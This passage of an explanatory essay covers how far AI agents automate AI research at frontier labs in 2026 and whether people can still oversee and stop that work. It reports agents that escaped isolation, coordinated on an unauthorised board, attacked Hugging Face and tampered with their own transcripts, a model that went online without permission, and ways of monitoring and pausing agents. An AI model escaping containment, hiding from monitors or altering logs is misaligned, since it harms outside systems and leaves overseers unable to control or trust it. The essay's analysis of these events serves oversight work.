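These percentages don't show how much less code people write, because the total has grown so much. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. That 20% includes code generated automatically by other software and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's tracking misses. Anthropic also warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates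 the gain in productivity.

Engineers increasingly give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two or three days.

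OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing per day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

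In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But agents often needed help with much shorter tasks. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

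That figure is a poor measure of how much help the agents needed, since an intervention could be a one-word correction or a new plan. It also covers six months in which the agents were improving, so the newest ones may need less help. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and it used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded.

### Designing experiments for a fixed score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents both designed and carried out research on how to train a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one.

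Researchers can score any proposed method by how much it recovers of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap. Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. In this example, the strong model would have reached 64.6% with the researchers' methods and 79.4% with the agents'.

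The agents had much more time, working 800 hours in total, whereas two people who each work a 40-hour week put in 80. But the agents were cheap, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. A more serious limitation is that their result, a nearly perfect score in the experiment, didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, which Anthropic considers their only meaningful contribution. It was important because, with a reliable score, an agent can check whether an idea worked without asking anyone and start on the next one immediately.

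### Loops that run alone inside a human-written test

Two systems from 2025 show how much AI can do without people once someone has written such a test. Google DeepMind announced the first, AlphaEvolve, in May. A person supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, the scoring program tests them, and the system builds on the versions that score well. It can repeat this cycle many times with nobody watching.

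Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1% because the calculation was only a small part of the training. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so this was a small case of AI helping to make its own successors. People chose which calculation to speed up and decided to use the faster version.

The second system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a coding agent that modifies itself. Jenny Zhang and colleagues started with a simple version, made up of a language model and some code that let it edit files and run commands. The agent rewrote that code to make itself a better programmer. New versions that still worked went into an archive, and any of them could become the parent of later versions, even if it scored below the best one. After 80 rounds, the success rate on a set of real programming problems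 had risen from 20% to 50%.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang and her colleagues replaced the proof with a test. The agent improved its tools and working methods, but it could not change the test, the rules for choosing parents or the language model's weights. This resembles what Engelbart's team tried to do, except that the agent itself thought of the improvements.

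No human step sets the pace while either system runs, so both pass the pace test for a small part of AI research. People still decide what counts as an improvement because they write the test for it. This works as long as someone can define a good result in advance, in a form a computer can check, but much of AI research has no such test.

### Choosing what to try next

When there is no score to follow, researchers have to make many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested models on such decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how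 the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice.

Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 had managed 51%.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor decision, which favored the models. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held for all poor and strong decisions, more than two-thirds of decisions would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to beat the researchers overall. Few of Anthropic's researchers are likely to make poor decisions that often.

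To hand the model only the decisions that were about to go wrong, a researcher would have to know which ones they were, and anyone who knew that could probably avoid the mistakes anyway. The experiment also used Claude as the judge, and nobody carried out the suggestions to see where they led. Its best evidence is the rise from 51% to 64% in about five months, because both models were tested on the same decisions with the same kind of judge.

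### Two papers that agents failed to write

A whole research project requires more than a series of sensible next steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model that could make the model unreliable.

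For each paper, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 received the main research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to chips for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their findings.

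The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering, however, had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and request a more readable draft. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers noticed similarities to their own early approaches.

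The agents went wrong after those ideas ran into trouble. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It then spent the rest of the time arguing in a paper that no approach of that kind would work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

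Criticism didn't rescue either project. The agents could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and these systems found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

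Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first setup had caused the failings. This agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, but most of the other failings recurred.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question, which they had worked on for months, not days. The core research team disclosed that some members were already known for thinking that imminent, runaway self-improvement is unlikely. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's most capable models, so stronger agents may do better.

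The agents behind Anthropic's 97% result also chose and ran their own experiments, but unlike these agents, they could reliably tell from a score when an idea had failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the progress in leading models depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from raising well-defined scores, these agents' failure to write a good paper will do little to slow the loop.

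### Dividing the chips and releasing the model

People keep the most control over the decisions that commit the most money. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or deploy a system. It also classified what its agents wrote by type of research activity and found that very little of it was high-level planning.

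The classification is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts tokens. An agent may need 50,000 tokens to write a program and only 20 to recommend which of two programs to use. If researchers usually followed such recommendations, agents could influence planning heavily while writing very little about it.

In August, OpenAI's managers used their control over compute to redirect research within days, but they hardly reduced the amount of it. On 7 August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training that OpenAI analysed. Researchers found other uses for most of those chips, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

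People also decide how much compute goes to safety. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* People still make the final decision about whether to release a model, too. For example, OpenAI recently cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though customers wanted more capable agents.

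### What Anthropic means by "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to summarise the whole division of labour in one number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person does. Three of the levels matter most here:

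- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

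The word "leads" could mislead, because a person still writes the prompt. A building contractor who is given a plan and a budget leads construction in the same sense, but doesn't decide that the town needs a library. So the 26% is the share of work in which people let AI decide most of how the work is done. It isn't a share of progress, because a manager's one-hour decision may affect the next model more than a month of coding, yet make up very little of the work.

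Outsiders can't reproduce the number because Anthropic based it on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The company plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations check such figures. In an earlier outside review, in May 2026, METR concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff cited in one of the company's risk reports provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how its questions were framed.

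*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures that don't depend on anyone's rating of how much AI contributed. Companies could report what share of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour, or how researchers divide their time, which should change if people move from doing research to directing it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to describe their progress favorably. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June essay. The most credible parts of these reports are those that make the companies' tools look worse, such as the 20% result and OpenAI's count of interventions.

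### Why human guidance might last

Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay gives three reasons to expect people to remain important. The first is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can improve one score at a time, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model, and a model with a better score isn't always more useful. Lambert is wary of big claims about automation partly because he heard them as a doctoral student. "AutoML", which used algorithms to search for better network designs and settings, caused great excitement then but never changed his job.

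His second reason is that people can think of only so many good instructions. A researcher who goes from one agent to three or four gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Agents can also assign tasks to other agents, and OpenAI's figures already include agents that other agents started. Lambert expects these agents to run short of worthwhile tasks too, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

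Lambert's last reason is about power inside companies. Leaders have to decide which teams get chips worth billions of dollars, and he thinks they are unlikely to give them to AI systems to run their own experiments. He doesn't expect this to slow progress much. But it may be the most important of the three reasons for the control test, because it could hold however capable AI becomes, as long as leaders still want the final say when a rival might move faster by giving it up.

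Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the shadow evaluations, made a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge of them. When machines took over manual labour, many workers moved to operating and supervising the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in the same way, including specifying what it should do. They also expect companies to want this control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

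Their prediction describes Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 quite well, since researchers there now spend much of their time directing and checking agents. But much of the argument for gradual change rests on how slowly organisations such as hospitals adopt new tools, and AI companies don't have that problem. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months. Factory machines also differed from AI in that they never became better at supervising than the people who supervised them.

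### Judgement may be one more skill

Anthropic accepts that its people are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It calls this "research taste" and suggests that it may be just another ability that AI will acquire in time, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The company made a bolder forecast in a presentation to prospective investors when it was selling shares. Willison (2026) quotes its claim that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", meaning improvements that get more out of the same computing power.

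There is some evidence of improvement. Besides the rise from 51% to 64%, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged these results too, and they come from sessions where a person nearby could notice when the work had gone wrong. The shadow evaluations suggest that longer projects are harder because agents don't know when to abandon a plan.

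In those evaluations, the AI reviewers were much better at spotting the papers' faults than the agents were at fixing them. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as a score to train agents. That would turn open-ended research into the sort of problem that AI already handles well, which could help close the gap. But Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers to review, so they couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected every paper, which would make them useless for training.

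Anthropic also argues that taste in choosing problems may matter less than people think. Fundamental ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and in between, most progress comes from making systems larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI development could keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because each researcher would be directing far more work. Lambert's point that a person can think of only so many tasks applies here. But Anthropic's staff and models already produce far more ideas than the company has the capacity to pursue, so the scarce skill there is choosing among them.

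### Setting goals for work that nobody follows

Researchers who steer more work also know less about each part of it. In August, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of about 25 hours for each eight-hour day of human work. A researcher who spent two hours a day reading the agents' work would have less than five minutes for each hour of it, and an agent can write much more in an hour than a person can.

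Suppose a researcher asks AI agents for a faster training method and goes home. Overnight, the agents try 200 ideas, discard 197 and summarize the other three. In the morning she picks one. She chose the goal and made the final decision, so her company could truthfully report that people set its priorities and judged the results. But the agents decided which ideas she would see and what she would know about them. If they had dropped the best idea after a poor test, as the agent in the shadow evaluation may have done, she would have no reason to suspect it.

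A researcher who chooses the goal but relies on summaries guides the work less closely than Watt guided the development of his engine. Watt chose his goal too, but he also knew why the separate condenser saved steam, so he could tell a real improvement from a lucky trial. The researcher can still change the goal or cut the budget, but she is less able to notice that the goal was badly worded or that a result is too good to be true.

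People can avoid this by reading more of the work, but that slows the research. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. Claude now also checks every proposed change, which saves time but gives staff less reason to study the code themselves. One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

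## Can people correct a loop that runs faster than they do?

A company can put a person at every step of AI research and still be unable to correct its mistakes. Someone has to notice an error, understand it well enough to choose a remedy, and apply it before the damage becomes permanent. Suppose a faulty data file makes a model worse at following instructions. If a researcher spots this on the first day of training, she can stop the run and replace the file. If she spots it three months later, the company has to train the model again, and by then the faulty model may have written code for other projects.

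In 2024 a group of scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that such approval is meaningless if the person who gives it doesn't understand the work. But people already control some processes that run too fast for anyone to follow, mainly by deciding in advance what should slow or stop them.

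### Delayed neutrons in a reactor

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Nearly all of these neutrons appear at once, and each might take about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. If each generation of fissions were 0.22% larger than the last, a reactor's power would grow about ninefold every second, far too fast for an operator to respond.

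About 0.65% of the neutrons come from fragments of split nuclei that take time to decay, so they appear about 13 seconds later on average. These late neutrons lengthen the average generation time about 85-fold, to a little under a tenth of a second. With the same 0.22% excess, power now takes about 14 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, instead of less than half a second. That gives operators and machinery time to move the control rods, which absorb neutrons.

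The delay helps only while the chain reaction depends on the late neutrons. Operators keep the reactor in a state where the immediate neutrons alone can't sustain the reaction. If each generation exceeds the last by more than about 0.65%, the immediate neutrons alone can sustain the growth, and no control rod moves fast enough to stop it. Heat usually weakens the reaction, but perhaps too late to save the reactor.

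Designers can also get a brake wrong. In 1986 operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the control rods had graphite tips that briefly strengthened the reaction as they moved into the core.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US futures and share regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes one crisis in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and another in individual shares.

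A feedback loop drove down the price of the E-Mini. A fund was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of the contracts. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of these contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

The exchange had software that stopped trading for five seconds when the price was about to move too far. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the E-Mini then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 points in three minutes. The pause gave new buyers time to enter the market, though nobody could have worked out in five seconds what had gone wrong. The regulators didn't publish their full explanation until the end of September.

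Individual shares had no such brake, and some of them traded for a penny. The market-wide halts that exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash were not triggered, because the overall fall didn't reach their threshold. Exchanges later reversed some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In June the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.

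### Brakes on a system that can adapt to them

A reactor shuts down when its measured power passes a limit, and an exchange halts trading when a price moves too far. AI companies can count chips, costs and alerts, but no instrument reliably measures whether a model has learned the wrong goal or whether a new training method has a hidden flaw.

Neutrons also can't adapt to control rods. Traders can adapt to new rules, but people have to rewrite the trading programs, which may take days or weeks. An AI agent that treats a limit as an obstacle can look for a way past it during the same task, as some agents did in the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Engineers can still design brakes for such agents in advance, but they have to test the brakes against agents that try to defeat them, and repeat the tests for each more capable model.

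The most dependable ways to stop a model are those it can't interfere with. If a model has no access to the switch that cuts power to its chips, its intelligence makes no difference once somebody uses the switch. But a person or a monitoring system still has to recognise the problem in time.

### More code than people can read

Suppose a team writes 4,000 lines of code a day, and its reviewers have just enough time to read them all. One line in a thousand contains a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the code they read. The team therefore misses 1.6 serious errors a day.

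Over the next two years, AI increases the team's output 16-fold, while hiring increases the time available for review by 44%. The reviewers can read only 9% of the code, so the team misses about 60 errors a day, 38 times as many as before. Even if AI made half as many errors per line as people, the team would miss about 30. The reviewers could try to cover all the code by reading eleven times as fast, but they would catch fewer of the errors in what they read.

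*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this at a real software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many changes on average, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

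The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had grown so much, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many faults, including code that works but is hard to maintain. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so the setting was unusually favourable for gains in output.

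Studies of open-source software have had different results on how closely people review AI's work. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than human changes did. Reviewers may be more suspicious of an agent than of a colleague who uses one. Comment counts can overstate human review, since software wrote about half the comments at the company in He's study.

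Bodkin and colleagues found that output had increased in leading open-source AI projects, while people wrote fewer review comments per line of code, and far fewer on code from accounts that run many agents automatically.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Even reviewers with enough time can miss an error if a machine has already checked the work. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had to watch the gauges themselves.

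Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right category for 82% of images when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group went from about 80% to 20%.

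These results suggest a problem with the silent approvals at He's company. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, while others may have just seen that an AI had passed it and approved it, and the records look the same in both cases.

People who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies" of automation, because operators get less practice at a task but have to take over when it is hardest. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average didn't finish significantly faster. But over-trust isn't inevitable. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 1996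 that people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

### When AI checks AI

Some researchers at OpenAI already have AI read much of what AI produces. One of them, who posts as roon, wrote that they had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first astra produced. Roon thought that people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

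AI review can work much better than human review that has fallen far behind. In the example of the growing team, an AI that read all the code and caught 90% of the errors would miss about six errors a day instead of 60. But if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, the two share blind spots, so the same kinds of error could build up in the code used to train the next model. That model might inherit the blind spots and take over as reviewer.

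A company can limit this risk by running ordinary software tests, using models from other companies and having people read a random sample of the work. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tells an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether the usual monitoring catches it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated monitoring, so a company could pass even if its staff no longer understood the research.

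### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had isolated the agents from the internet and switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got out and attacked some of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

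The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't establish until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. There had been warnings before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in its research systems in early July. People designed the tests and ran the computers, but they didn't recognise these events as parts of a larger problem.

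Understanding what the agents had done took much longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research, came out on 26 August. The agents had also found ways to tamper with their own transcripts, which investigators would normally use to reconstruct events.

OpenAI concluded that the monitoring on its released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, an available safeguard could have kept up with the agents, but the company hadn't applied it to its own research. The incident is stronger evidence of poor preparation than of a loop that people could no longer control. But a company under pressure to move quickly may repeat that mistake with a more capable model.

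OpenAI handled another problem that summer more successfully. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that only some of the company's staff could use. These employees saw failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access before the model reached customers. It then turned the failures into new tests and improved its safeguards before restoring limited access.

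### How the pauses began and ended

After the Hugging Face attack and the early warnings about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic reported in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks.

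OpenAI also introduced a rule that works somewhat like the five-second trading halt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that automated monitors inspect every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the activity, even if they don't yet understand the problem. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

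On 20 September, a model in training gained internet access without permission and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic stop had failed, which confused the staff.

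The model didn't identify the person, so the delay seems to have done little harm. A delay like this could matter much more with a large group of agents. If all 1,200 agents from July had kept going for two and a half hours, they would have worked a combined 3,000 hours, about as much as one person works in a year and a half.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened its security and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet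 that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of agent actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided that the fixes were good enough. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it describes as the most capable models it has made available outside the company.

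The pauses show that people could still stop training in 2026, even when it was expensive, but not that they could stop it early enough, since OpenAI's agents had already reached systems that should have been closed to them. The pauses were also short. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, 11 days is less than a tenth of that time. No public account describes a model trying to prevent a pause, so these cases are weak evidence about whether people could stop a model that resisted.

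### Slowing the rounds down

After these incidents, several researchers and company leaders proposed brakes that would apply before something went wrong. Some of the main ideas appear below.

| Proposal | What it would do | How competition affects it |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory delay before new models do AI research | Lengthen each round | A company that waits alone falls behind |
| A cap on computing for research into new capabilities | Limit how much companies can try in each round | Companies may relabel research to avoid the cap |
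| Published generation times | Warn people that rounds are getting shorter | Companies may withhold figures that could help rivals |
| Outside evaluators | Find problems that staff have missed or played down | Companies may restrict what evaluators see or publish |
| Required safety cases | Prevent work until a company shows it is safe enough | Companies have a reason to argue for easier standards |

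Eli Lifland and colleagues have proposed a compulsory delay along with a cap on computing. The delay is the closest analogue to delayed neutrons. Suppose each new model is 30% more capable than the last, and each round takes three months. Capability then nearly triples in a year. If a company had to wait another three months before using each new model for research, capability would rise by only 69% a year.

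The comparison also shows how the delay could fail. Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable only while the neutrons released immediately can't sustain the reaction alone. Similarly, a delay for new models would leave companies free to improve the software around their existing ones, and Ord estimates that a round of those improvements can take seconds. The delay would set the pace only if these quick improvements soon ran out, rather than feeding one another indefinitely.

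In Burtsev's model, a delay slows the build-up of improvements but doesn't prevent it. Human review can prevent it by blocking some improvements, since an improvement strengthens the loop only if it passes review and testing and gets into the next model. Suppose the reproduction number would be 1.5 if all the potential gains got through. If only 60% do, it falls to 0.9, and the effect of each improvement fades. Automating the review could raise it above 1 again, so a company that removes its review bottleneck may also remove one of the things that kept the loop from amplifying itself.

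Publishing generation times wouldn't directly slow the loop, but governments would need them to set a sensible delay or to see that rounds were getting shorter. Companies would have to report several generation times, since a steady three months for training could hide rapid changes in other parts of the loop.

### Who decides when to stop?

It is hard to set a precise limit on how automated AI research should become. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. For example, a company might stay below a limit on the share of code that AI writes while letting AI choose all the experiments.

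A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It avoids the need for a single number. Regulators in some countries already require safety cases for nuclear plants. The company has to make its argument before it starts work, so it can't go ahead just because nobody has found a problem. Tomek Korbak and colleagues have outlined such an argument for AI models that might be working against their developers, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated a complete one.

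Outside evaluators could check that evidence, and they have less reason than the company to want the work to continue. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR has already uncovered useful information through its work at both companies. But evaluators who can only report a problem have less power than a regulator who can order a company to stop.

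Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to test the people as well as the systems. An independent auditor would choose an experiment or a change to a training method, then ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They would need to understand its design thoroughly and its results well, but they wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of a model that nobody understands. If they failed, the work would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's right to release anything.

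Auditors would examine only a sample of projects, to keep the cost down. If staff don't understand 10% of their projects, an auditor who checks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that they don't understand. If they don't understand 2%, the chance is 33%. The audits would be much better at finding a general decline in understanding than a single dangerous project. Nobody has tried them at an AI company yet. Even people who understand an experiment perfectly can be wrong about its consequences.

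Companies have an obvious reason to resist slowing down unless their rivals do too. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek news report, the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

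OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But an 11-day pause sets a company back much less than a three-month delay in every round. If only one company accepted that delay, it would fall further behind each time, so the delay probably depends on a law or an agreement that covers its competitors too.
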